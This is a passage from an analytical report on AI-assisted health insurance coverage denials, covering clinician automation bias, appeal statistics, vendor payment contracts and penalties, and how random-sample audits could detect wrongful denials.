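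Experiments in other areas of medicine show how hard it can be for clinicians to catch an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists classify scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 46 percent. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and explanations of the predictions did not significantly help.

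Newer models make fewer mistakes, but these experiments measured how people respond when a model is wrong. A better model might make reviewers less watchful. The clinicians in the experiments had no savings target and no supervisor counting their cases. But a coverage reviewer can check a request against written rules, which may make some errors easier to spot than errors in reading a mammogram.

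Human sign-off is most useful when the reviewer has time to read the file and forms an opinion before seeing the AI's output. At EviCore, a pace of 15 decisions an hour left reviewers four minutes for each. At CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, reviewers could see predictive models' results while deciding on requests, although the company said it did not direct them to look.

### How many denials reach an appeal?

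Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, and about 3.6 million were never appealed.

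Newer figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers only nonurgent requests to the largest insurers. In 2025, 67 percent of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage and 43 percent in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. The drop from 80.7 to 67 percent may reflect the different data rather than a change in decisions. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

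Consumers appeal a much smaller share of denied bills under marketplace insurance plans. In 2024, they appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, according to a KFF analysis quoted by Likelier, a website that compiles statistics. Those denials include many kinds of billing dispute, so they are not directly comparable with refusals of treatment.

The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

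| Denials | Appealed | Appeals won, fully or partly | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2025, largest insurers | Not published | 67% | Unknown |
| Marketplace requests, 2025, largest insurers | Not published | 43% | Unknown |
| Marketplace bills, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | About 0.1% |
| Traditional Medicare requests, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | About 2% |

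Who decides the appeal may explain some of the differences. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace plans have no such automatic step. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers may review their own denials more carefully when they know an outsider will review any they uphold.

### Why the success rate can't reveal the rate of wrong denials

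Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients and doctors appeal 100 of them and win 80. That 80 percent success rate applies only to the appealed denials, because nobody has reexamined the other 900. Even if every appeal decision is correct, the share of all 1,000 denials that are wrong could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent.

| If the 900 unappealed denials were... | Wrong among the 900 | Wrong among all 1,000 |
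|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 80 (8%) |
| Wrong half as often as the appealed ones | 360 | 440 (44%) |
| Wrong as often as the appealed ones | 720 | 800 (80%) |
| All wrong | 900 | 980 (98%) |

Appealed denials are not a random sample. A doctor's office with limited time will pick the cases it expects to win, which would make the unappealed denials more often correct. But patients also give up for reasons unrelated to the merits. They may be too ill, may not know they can appeal, or may find it easier to pay a $350 bill. An executive at a New York hospice and palliative care hospital told STAT that appeals can last up to two and a half years, and that patients with three months left often die before a decision.

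Many news stories and social media posts say nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the UnitedHealth lawsuit, which based it on the share of challenged denials that patients won. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and we can't work out the error rate for the other 998 from those two.

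A worse appeals system can have a higher success rate. Suppose two insurers each issue 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong. The first makes appealing so difficult that only 50 people with very strong cases try, and 45 win. The second makes it easy, so 300 people appeal and 150 win. The first insurer's success rate is 90 percent and the second's is 50 percent, but the second has corrected more than three times as many wrong denials.

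In 2019, people appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and won a little over 80 percent of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 6 percent of all denials. The inspector general's figure of 13 percent wrong denials is from the same year, so the two can be roughly compared. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of those wrong denials, appeals would have fixed only about half of them.

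In the earlier example, a contract that took back the vendor's fee after a successful appeal deterred deliberate wrong denials only if appeals reversed more than 92 percent of them. The Medicare Advantage figures suggest that the real share is far lower.

An insurer can also improve its record on appeals without helping the people who don't appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated goal of making "the correct decision early in the process". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the effort might focus on cases likely to be appealed rather than on wrong denials in general. The emails do not show that the company built such a system.

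If 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and 80 of those would be overturned on appeal, the insurer could identify the 80 in advance and approve them. Those patients would get their care sooner. The success rate on appeal would fall from 80 percent to zero because only the 20 losing appeals would remain. The other 50 wrong denials would still stand.

### Were the denials wrong, or was the paperwork incomplete?

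Insurers and vendors often explain reversals by saying the first request lacked a document that the appeal supplied. EviCore gives missing information as its most common reason for denial, and KFF accepts this as a possible explanation for high appeal success rates. If 60 of the 80 successful appeals included a record the reviewer had never received, only 20 of those denials were mistakes given the evidence the reviewer had.

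Some evidence supports this. UnitedHealthcare's working group was looking for ways to collect better clinical information at the start. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests still arrived through the insurer's general website, and a naviHealth employee said that requests entered through naviHealth's own checklist were much less likely to need follow-up. Traditional Medicare's low success rate may also support it, because doctors there can usually add a missing record by resubmitting the request, so fewer of those cases should end up as appeals.

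A reviewer can often prevent a denial for missing paperwork by asking for the document. In April 2022, naviHealth told the staff who took requests by phone, "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions". Avoiding coaching is reasonable, since a doctor's office that knows the right answer may give it whether or not it is true. Telling the office that a therapist's note is missing doesn't carry the same risk, but a vendor paid from savings could lose its fee if the call leads to an approval.

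Insurers do not have to publish why denials are reversed, so outsiders can't tell how many reversals were about paperwork. Patients wait for care whether or not paperwork was the reason.

### Winning too late, or more than once

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. An algorithm predicted a 15-day nursing home stay, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon afterward, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost her first two appeals. A judge ruled in her favor in late November, about a month after she went home with a bill of almost $40,000. The appeal corrected the payment, but she had received the care only because her family risked owing that money.

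In long stays, an insurer can also issue a new denial after losing an appeal. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery in 2022, won two appeals against naviHealth's decisions to stop paying for his nursing home. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and he lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and was back in the hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis, though that doesn't prove that the denial caused or worsened his illness.

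### What gets past both safeguards

Suppose software flags 1,000 requests for denial and 200 of them meet the rules. If doctors sign every denial without reading the file, all 200 patients receive a wrong denial. If 10 percent of those patients appeal and 80 percent of the appeals succeed, appeals correct 16 denials and leave 184. If the doctors instead read carefully and catch half of the mistakes, 100 wrong denials go out, and at the same appeal and success rates, appeals correct 8 and leave 92. If the doctors still sign without reading but the appeal rate doubles, 168 wrong denials remain.

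On these numbers, careful reading by the reviewer helps far more than appeals do, and it helps before the patient has lost any time. But a reviewer can't consider records that nobody sent, and one who applies an overly strict guideline will keep denying covered care. An appeal can correct those mistakes because it brings new evidence and sometimes an independent reviewer.

Human sign-off and appeals are least likely to correct wrong denials of cheap services, because the claims are worth too little to justify a careful reading by the reviewer or an appeal by the patient. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden was one of the few who did. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven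 months after the test.

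## Which payment terms would reward correct decisions?

Many wrong denials remain despite clinician sign-off and appeals, so it matters whether a contract gives the vendor a reason to avoid issuing them. The table shows what each of the main payment terms rewards and how a vendor could exploit it.

| Payment term | What it rewards | How a vendor could exploit it | Where buyers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
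| Flat fee | Cheap work | Read as little as possible | Evolent Health's per-member contracts, HMRC's 2013 pilot |
| Fee returned after an overturn | Denials that nobody overturns | Make it harder to appeal or resubmit | Medicare's recovery audits, WISeR, HMRC |
| Small quality adjustment | Denials, and a little care | Accept the deduction and deny more | WISeR |
| Penalty for wrong denials | Denials that are probably right | Hide mistakes from the checker | HMRC's charge for reworked cases |
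| Pay for errors found in both directions | Finding large errors | Look mainly for the more lucrative kind | Medicare's recovery audits |
| Capped savings | Denials up to the cap | Stop looking once it reaches the cap | HMRC, a Maryland program for physicians |
| Pay for accuracy on a checked sample | A good score | Add easy cases or influence the sample | HMRC, US food assistance |

Under the first three terms in the table, the vendor loses little or nothing from a wrong denial.

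### How large would a penalty have to be?

Take the earlier example of a treatment that costs V = $5,000, where a wrong denial does H = $15,000 of harm and p is the chance that the request meets the rules. The vendor earns a share s of V for each denial. Suppose a checker finds each wrong denial with probability q and charges the vendor a penalty F. Leaving aside appeals and review costs, the vendor gains from denying when

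sV > p × q × F, which is the same as p < sV / (qF).

A reviewer who counts both kinds of mistake denies when p < V / (V + H). The vendor will draw the same line if

F = s(V + H) / q.

With a 25 percent share and a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty is 0.25 × $20,000 / 0.05, or $100,000 for each wrong denial the checker finds.

The buyer could instead check a random sample of denials and apply the sample's error rate to all of them. The penalty is then s(V + H), or $5,000, for each estimated wrong denial. If a vendor issues 1,000 denials and 100 are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain five wrong ones on average. With five in the sample, the vendor pays $500,000 whether the buyer charges $100,000 for each of them or $5,000 for each of the estimated 100.

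The smaller figure exposes the vendor to just as much luck as the larger one, even though it sounds fairer. One more wrong denial in the sample of 50 adds $100,000 to the bill under either method. A larger sample reduces that risk.

With this penalty, a correct denial earns the vendor $1,250, a quarter of the $5,000 saving. A wrong denial costs it $3,750 on average (the $5,000 penalty minus the $1,250 fee), a quarter of the $15,000 harm. Because the vendor has the same share in the saving and the harm, the decision that pays it best is also the best decision for someone who counts both kinds of mistake.

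The penalty also gives the vendor a stronger financial reason to read requests carefully. For a request with a 60 percent chance of meeting the rules, a closer review that settles whether it does is worth up to $500 to the vendor, compared with at most $60 when the vendor only had to return its fee after an overturn.

### Putting a figure on harm

The treatment's cost is on a price list, but nobody publishes a price for H, the harm of going without it. The right penalty per estimated wrong denial is $1,750 if H is $2,000 and $38,750 if H is $150,000. A buyer that writes $2,000 into the contract when the true harm is $15,000 gives the vendor a reason to deny requests that have up to a 71 percent chance of meeting the rules.

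Harm also varies between patients who need the same service. A single average would make the vendor too strict with the patients who have the most to lose and too lenient with the others. A buyer could set separate figures for groups of services, but it would still have to decide how to weigh a month of severe back pain against $5,000.

Past compensation is a poor guide. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had paid £86,815 in compensation by mid-December 2016 for complaints about cases that Concentrix handled. That is about £2.50 for each of the 35,000 decisions that claimants overturned, though many of those claimants had gone without their tax credits for weeks.

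A buyer who counts every error equally is still making a judgment about harm. In the formula, counting errors equally means setting H equal to V, which puts the line at 0.5 and the penalty at $2,500.

The contract's estimate of the chance of detection can also be wrong. If it assumes that checkers find 5 percent of wrong denials and they find only 2.5 percent, a $100,000 penalty puts the vendor's line at 0.5 instead of 0.25. A buyer that checks a random sample at least knows what fraction of denials it checked, while one that relies on complaints has to guess how many wrong denials nobody complained about.

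### Why Concentrix's accuracy deduction was too small

HMRC's contract with Concentrix tied the commission to the accuracy of sampled decisions. This came closest to charging a vendor for estimated errors, but the deduction for each wrong refusal was much smaller than the commission.

Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 decisions and denies 160 of them, about the same proportion as at Concentrix. At $1,250 per denial, it earns $200,000 in fees. One more wrong denial earns it another $1,250 but lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which costs it only about $200. The penalty is small because accuracy is measured across all 1,000 decisions, including many approvals that are easy to get right.

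If the buyer measured accuracy only among denials, each wrong denial would cost the vendor about $1,250. That would cancel the fee but not charge the vendor for the harm.

The contract also let HMRC charge Concentrix £240 for each case that HMRC had to rework because Concentrix had not followed its guidance. The charge was the same however much the claimant had lost, and HMRC does not appear to have collected it. No published coverage-review contract seems to base penalties on the harm to patients.

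### Large charges for errors in food assistance

The federal government will soon impose much larger charges for payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). State agencies decide who qualifies for this food assistance, but until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) reports that from fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, each state's share of the cost will depend on its payment error rate. States will therefore face a financial penalty based on a checked sample of cases, although they are not vendors and earn no share of savings.

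A state with an error rate of at least 6 but below 8 percent will pay 5 percent of its benefit costs. That share rises to 10 and then 15 percent at higher error rates. USDA, which runs the program, put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent (USDA 2026).

The rate counts both overpayments, at 9.28 percent, and underpayments, at 1.33 percent, so a state can't improve its score by paying eligible families too little. But it leaves out eligible families whom the state turns away. These figures come from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the charge. The analysis also reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible people to get benefits.

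SNAP participation has already fallen by more than 4.5 million people. The same law also narrowed eligibility, so we can't tell from this figure how many people lost benefits because states wanted a better score. But a state that refuses an uncertain application avoids the risk of an overpayment, and the refusal doesn't count as an error in that score even if the family was eligible.

The charge also changes abruptly at certain error rates, so a state with a higher error rate can owe less. Georgia, with an error rate of 15.21 percent, will pay nothing in fiscal year 2028 because the law delays the charge for states with rates of at least 13.33 percent. Florida, at 12.97 percent, may owe about $900 million. A charge that rose smoothly with the number of errors would avoid this.

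States have manipulated their samples for much smaller rewards. USDA used to pay bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates. In a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Virginia's social services department admitted that a consultant had trained its checkers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct. If they couldn't, they were told to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The Department of Justice alleged that the same consultant's advice had biased Louisiana's checks and helped the state collect bonuses it had not earned.

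A penalty for wrong denials would tempt a review vendor to hide them, so the vendor should not choose which denials the buyer checks, remove cases from the sample or decide which denials count as errors.

### Rewarding errors in both directions

Medicare's recovery auditors earn a percentage of both the overpayments and the underpayments they find, but they still report far more overpayments. Paying the same percentage for both doesn't give auditors an equal incentive to look for each if one kind of error is larger, more common or easier to find.

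This term also works poorly for prior authorization, because a reviewer who decides new requests has no earlier mistakes to correct. The buyer could instead hire a second firm to reread the vendor's decisions and pay that firm for each wrong denial or wrong approval it finds. In the $5,000 example, the reward for finding a wrong denial should be three times the reward for finding a wrong approval, because the harm from a wrong denial is three times the money at stake.

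The second firm would then profit from disagreeing with the vendor, so someone with no stake in the result would have to settle their disputes. The arrangement could still find mistakes that neither patients nor doctors had challenged.

### Capping the vendor's savings

A vendor that earns $1,250 per denial, with its denial fees capped at $100,000, reaches the cap after 80 denials. If it must also return the fee for any denial overturned on appeal, it has a reason to deny the 80 requests that most clearly break the rules, because those denials are the most likely to stand.

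The cap on paid denials has to be close to the number of requests that should be denied. With a cap of 80, if 300 requests break the rules, the vendor has no financial reason to deny the last 220. If only 20 break the rules, it can still profit from 60 wrong denials.

Maryland uses a cap in a program that shares savings with physicians, not review vendors. According to its *EQIP Introduction Policy Guide* (2026), the state's health cost commission (HSCRC) first checks whether savings have reached a minimum, then calculates the shared amount, adjusts it for quality and applies the cap. The Concentrix contract also had a term to prevent excessive profits, but the company never earned enough to trigger it.

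A minimum savings threshold can be dangerous in a review contract. Suppose a vendor earns nothing until its savings for the year reach $1 million, and then earns 25 percent of the total. If it has saved $995,000 by late December, one more $5,000 denial would earn it $250,000 in fees.

### Contracts for a model that someone else builds

*Delegated Classification*, the earlier study by Saig and colleagues, also works out the best contract for a client that hires a firm to build a prediction model. The client tests the finished model on cases the firm has not seen and pays according to how many the model gets right.

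When the firm has two choices, such as a small or a large training set, the contract that needs the smallest budget has the client pay the full amount if the test result is more likely to have come from the large training set, and nothing otherwise. If better results are always stronger evidence of more work, the client pays the full amount for any result that reaches a set pass mark.

Suppose careful work costs the firm $60,000 more than careless work. A carefully built model passes the test 90 percent of the time, and a careless one 30 percent. Careful work raises the firm's chance of payment by 60 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $60,000 / 0.6, or $100,000. If the test distinguished them less well, with pass rates of 80 and 50 percent, the payment would have to be at least $200,000.

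The best contract has the same form as the best statistical test for telling careful work from careless work. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. A more informative test lets the client offer a smaller payment.

When the firm can choose among many levels of effort, a pass mark is still the best choice if extra spending has diminishing returns. A pass mark was the cheapest contract in more than 85 percent of the cases examined. But the client has to know roughly how accuracy improves with more data. When the client overestimated that improvement even slightly and set the mark too high, the firm's best response was to do the minimum.

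A buyer of coverage reviews can use the main lesson, which is to pay for results on cases the vendor has not seen. Three of the model's assumptions fit coverage review badly:

- **Correct answers:** The client has to know the right answer for every test case. In coverage review, independent clinicians would have to decide those cases, because past denials include past mistakes.
- **The vendor's motive:** The firm in the model wants to save on labor. A vendor with a savings share also profits from errors in one direction.
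- **A fixed model:** The client tests the model once. A review vendor could pass the test and change its threshold the next day.

### Checking more cheaply, and leaving early

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026), an overview of contracts for AI services, reports that several AI companies now promote pricing based on outcomes. It stresses that more accurate evaluation allows better incentives but costs the client more.

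In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) studied a way to save on evaluation in which the client looks at a cheap signal first and pays for a detailed check only when that signal suggests the check is worthwhile. In one experiment based on chatbot answers, the client's best contract was to check only short answers, paying $0.47 if the answer beat a reference answer, and to pay $0.03 for long answers without checking them. The client did 14 percent better than under the best contract without this two-step process.

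A buyer of coverage reviews could likewise start with a computer search for denials that look unusual and pay clinicians to read those. It would still need a random sample of denials to estimate the overall error rate.

The researchers also show that a client who checks at random and can promise any payment could, in theory, make checks rarer and payments larger until checking costs almost nothing. They call such contracts impractical because the firm has a tiny chance of an enormous payment. The penalty formula has the same weakness. If a checker found only 0.1 percent of wrong denials, the penalty for each would be $5 million.

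One proposed remedy is a rule that a check can lower the firm's pay but never raise it. This would suit a review contract in which the buyer holds back part of the fee until the checks are complete.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers clients who can leave whenever they like. If a client pays for each success but leaves after the first one, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it may prefer a cheaper model that needs more attempts. In data on two older Claude models, the better one succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the cheaper one, but cost 3.4 times as much. If the client instead pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider earns nothing and has no reason to use the better model.

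Their solution bases the payment on all the evidence so far about which model the provider is using, so that good work is profitable no matter when the client leaves. The theory doesn't cover a client that waives a charge when it ends the contract, as HMRC did for Concentrix's overturned decisions. A review contract therefore needs to keep the vendor responsible for past denials after the contract ends.

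### Savings compared with what?

A fee set as a share of savings depends on a baseline, so whoever calculates the baseline can change the fee without changing any decision. A vendor has an obvious reason to choose a high baseline, but a buyer can also get it badly wrong. HMRC used a forecasting method agreed with the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, yet its first forecast of savings from the Concentrix contract was more than five times the final estimate.

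A baseline taken from past spending also causes problems, whether or not it is updated. Suppose a payer spent $10 million on scans last year and the vendor cuts that to $9 million. If the baseline then falls to $9 million, the vendor must deny more scans to earn anything next year. If it stays at $10 million, the vendor can collect the same fee for years, even if spending would have fallen anyway.

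WISeR avoids part of this problem by calculating a value for each denial instead of comparing total spending. CMS can switch to more recent claims after a major policy change, but it does not routinely update the discount for denials that Medicare was already making. According to a footnote in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*, the amount a doctor would have billed without the pilot is unknown.

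The formula also pays nothing for deterrence, which produced most of the savings in Shi's study of hospital audits. A vendor whose clear advice persuades doctors to stop ordering unnecessary injections therefore loses fees it might have earned.

A buyer could measure deterrence, and pay for it, by comparing total spending with spending in similar places that the vendor does not review. The comparison would need many doctors or hospitals in both groups, and other changes could still affect the groups differently. More seriously, nobody can check whether a request that was never sent would have met the rules. If doctors give up on requesting 200 injections at $5,000 each, a vendor with a 25 percent share of the savings earns $250,000, even if the patients needed the injections and the doctors gave up because of the paperwork.

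A penalty for wrong denials would give the vendor even more reason to discourage doctors from submitting requests, because it could avoid the penalty that way. It seems safer not to pay the vendor for deterring requests, even though it would then have less reason to help doctors get their requests right.

### Would vendors leave, or approve everything?

Under the $5,000 penalty, a vendor that issues 1,000 denials would earn $1.25 million in fees and lose all of it if 250 were wrong. If 13 percent were wrong, the rate the inspector general found in Medicare Advantage, it would keep $600,000. If 32 percent were wrong, it would owe the buyer $350,000. A small company might not be able to pay, and once it faced bankruptcy, further wrong denials would cost it nothing.

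Charges may lead some decision-makers to leave a program. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, surveyed 39 states about the SNAP charges, and four said they might have to pause or leave the program. The association wants Congress to delay the charges, so its members have a reason to stress this risk, but the charges are large enough to make it believable.

Mistakes by the checkers would also push vendors toward approving everything. If checkers wrongly labeled 25 percent of correct denials as errors, the expected penalty would cancel the vendor's whole fee even when the vendor was certain that a request broke the rules. Disagreement on that scale is plausible in medicine. In the Cupp case, one of four cardiology experts disagreed with the other three.

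*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of applicants who face audits. Accuracy is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter cheating. Auditing beyond that point only wrongly flags a larger number of honest applicants, and eventually qualified applicants stop applying.

A buyer can reduce these risks by lowering the fee and the penalty in proportion, without changing when the vendor chooses to deny a claim. The share s cancels out of the calculation, so the penalty for a wrong denial only has to remain four times the fee in this example. With a 2.5 percent share, a denial would earn $125 and the penalty would be $500. The buyer would also have to cover the $100 cost of having a clinician review a denial, or the vendor would approve too much.

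The buyer can also add a flat fee. In the earlier batch of 1,000 requests, a vendor paid a share of savings made $182,500 after review costs when appeals reversed every wrong denial. With the penalty, it would deny only the 100 weakest requests and make $65,000. A flat payment of about $118 per request would make up the difference. The vendor would receive this payment whether it approved or denied a request, so the payment would give it no reason to change its decisions.

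### When the buyer gains from wrong denials

The penalty in the formula depends on how much harm the buyer thinks a wrong denial does. If the buyer sets that harm, H, at zero, the vendor's threshold for approval rises to 1, and it profits from denying any request unless it is certain the request meets the rules. Much the same happens if the buyer sets a fair penalty but rarely checks the vendor's decisions.

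Insurers have little financial reason to adopt terms that reward correct decisions, because they would have to pay for checking the decisions, lose some of the savings and pay for care they had wrongly refused. Penalizing a vendor has even less effect when the insurer owns it, as UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, because the money stays within the group.

Even a government that wants correct decisions can undervalue the harm caused by wrong ones. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the Concentrix contract, criticized HMRC for placing too little importance on customer service and using "an inappropriate payment-by-results model".

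A penalty on the vendor doesn't automatically help patients who were wrongly denied care. If five of 50 sampled denials are wrong, and the estimated total is 100 wrong denials, the buyer can identify and pay for the care of the five patients in the sample. The other 95 remain unknown, and the buyer keeps both the vendor's penalty and the money it owed for their treatment.

A regulator could charge the insurer for the estimated harm of wrong denials, in addition to the cost of the care it withheld. This would give the insurer its own reason to lower the threshold for approving care, and it could pass a share of the charge on to its vendor.

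## Which audits would reveal a model tuned to deny?

The most direct way to count wrong denials is to draw a random sample of decisions and have independent clinicians decide the same requests again. Without a count, a buyer can't charge a vendor for wrong denials. Appeals give a poor count because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Many insurers now publish denial rates, but those include both correct and wrong denials.

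### What denial rates can and can't reveal

In Medicare Advantage, Elevance denied 5 percent of nonurgent requests in 2025 and UnitedHealth Group denied 17 percent, according to KFF. Insurers only have to publish percentages, not the number of requests, so these figures may not mean that UnitedHealth Group is more than three times as strict.

An insurer that requires permission for many routine services might receive 1,000 requests per 10,000 members and deny 5 percent of them, or 50. Another that requires permission for only a few expensive services might receive 300 requests per 10,000 members and deny 17 percent, or 51. Members of the two plans are about equally likely to get a denial. KFF found this pattern in earlier Medicare Advantage data, where insurers with more requests denied a smaller share and denials per member were similar.

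An overall denial rate can also hide high rates for the services where denials save the most. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers denied under 8 percent of requests overall, but much higher shares for two kinds of care after a hospital stay: 65 percent for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay and $24,000 for an inpatient rehabilitation stay.

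Denial rates are more informative when auditors compare reviewers who do the same job. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) made this comparison for nursing facility requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent.

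The gap could mean that naviHealth was stricter or that it received weaker requests. Reviewers denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 percent of the rest, so a contractor with more nursing home residents would deny more even if it applied the same standard. The inspector general wrote that "no specific denial rate is expected or correct" (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026).

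A sudden rise in a plan's denial rate is a good reason to examine individual case files. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. Yearly rates can't show which change, if any, caused the increase.

Better data on denials may become available. CMS is running a voluntary pilot to collect denial rates by service and expects to require them from 2027. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS collect data on each request, including which contractor decided it, and lists the recommendation as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026. Such data would show where to look for wrong denials, but someone would still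 have to read the cases to identify them.

### How to audit a sample of decisions

A workable audit has five steps:

1. The auditor gets a complete list of the vendor's decisions for a period and draws random samples of denials and approvals. The vendor has no part in the choice.
2. The auditor collects each file as it stood on the day of the decision and removes the outcome, the model's score and the vendor's name.
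3. Clinicians in the right specialty decide each request under the coverage rules that applied that day.
4. The auditor compares their answers with the vendor's and calculates the share of denials that were wrong and the share of approvals that were wrong.
5. The auditor repeats the exercise every year, and for every vendor, with the same instructions and a mixed pile of cases.

The sample size depends on how precise the answer has to be. If about 10 percent of denials are wrong and the buyer wants an estimate within 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the number of denials to read is

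n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 is the standard figure for 95 percent confidence. About 385 cases are enough whether the vendor issued 20,000 denials or 2 million. Narrowing the margin of error to 1 point takes nine times as many cases, or about 3,460.

Comparing two vendors takes more cases than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. The auditor needs about 680 denials from each vendor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 10 percent and a 15 percent error rate.

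The auditor should sample denials and approvals separately. If a vendor denies 8 percent of requests, a single random sample of 770 decisions would contain only about 62 denials. With 385 of each, the auditor can estimate both error rates to similar precision, then multiply each rate by the total number of denials or approvals. For example, if a vendor decided 100,000 requests, and 13 percent of its 8,000 denials and 5 percent of its 92,000 approvals were wrong, it made 1,040 wrong denials and 4,600 wrong approvals.

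### Why approvals belong in the sample

Including approvals in the audit sample makes it possible to hide the vendor's decisions from the clinicians reviewing the files. If every file is a denial, they know what the vendor decided and may defer to it or look for faults.

Distinguishing a strict vendor from a careless one also helps. The table uses the earlier batch of 1,000 requests, with 700 strong, 200 borderline and 100 weak. The careless vendor uses the same cutoff as the first vendor but confuses 20 of the strongest requests with 20 of the weakest.

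| | Denials that are wrong | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 0.25 | 10% | 13% |
| Line at 0.92 | 43% | 5% |
| Line at 0.25, careless | 27% | 15% |

Carelessness increases both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. Moving a model's threshold toward denial increases wrongful denials but reduces wrongful approvals, and that combination is the best statistical sign of a system tuned to deny. An audit of denials alone would find too many mistakes at both a careless vendor and one that had moved its threshold, without showing which was which.

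The pattern doesn't prove intent, because an overly strict guideline or a model trained on old wrong denials would also produce it. It could also come from many weak requests, since the share of denials that are wrong depends partly on what doctors send. So the auditor should also calculate the share of valid requests that the vendor denied. In this example, that share is about 1 percent with the line at 0.25 and 16 percent with the line at 0.92.

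### The inspector general's count of wrong denials

The best-known audit of this kind is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which covers one week in June 2019. Fifteen of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers listed every denial they had issued that week, almost 283,000 in all. The inspector general drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials at random. Seventy of these, such as denials of duplicate bills, turned out not to be real coverage decisions, which left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials.

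Coding experts compared each denial with the rules the insurer had cited. In 162 cases the answer also depended on medical need, so a physician read the records. If that physician thought the care was unnecessary, the denial counted as correct. If the physician thought it was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case. The denial counted as wrong only if they agreed that the care was necessary and a coding expert confirmed that it met the other rules.

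| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Estimated wrong denials that week | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Of those, reversed within three months | 343 (21%) | 10,140 (35%) |

The last row is especially useful because it comes from a random sample rather than from the people who chose to appeal. Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong prior authorization denials.

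Reading the files also showed why the denials happened. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, though Medicare's rules contained no such limit. Another insurer asked for records, already in the file, of a patient's earlier Botox treatment.

Software caused some of the wrong payment denials. One insurer's system should have sent certain bills to a person, but instead it picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, which made the therapist look out-of-network. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked about a $108 claim. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills.

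The study had several weaknesses. It was not blind, because it sampled only denials. The insurers supplied the medical records. The inspector general took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid burdening them. The two largest issued 42 percent of the prior authorization denials but supplied only 50 of the 247 cases. This widened the confidence interval and left too few cases to compare insurers.

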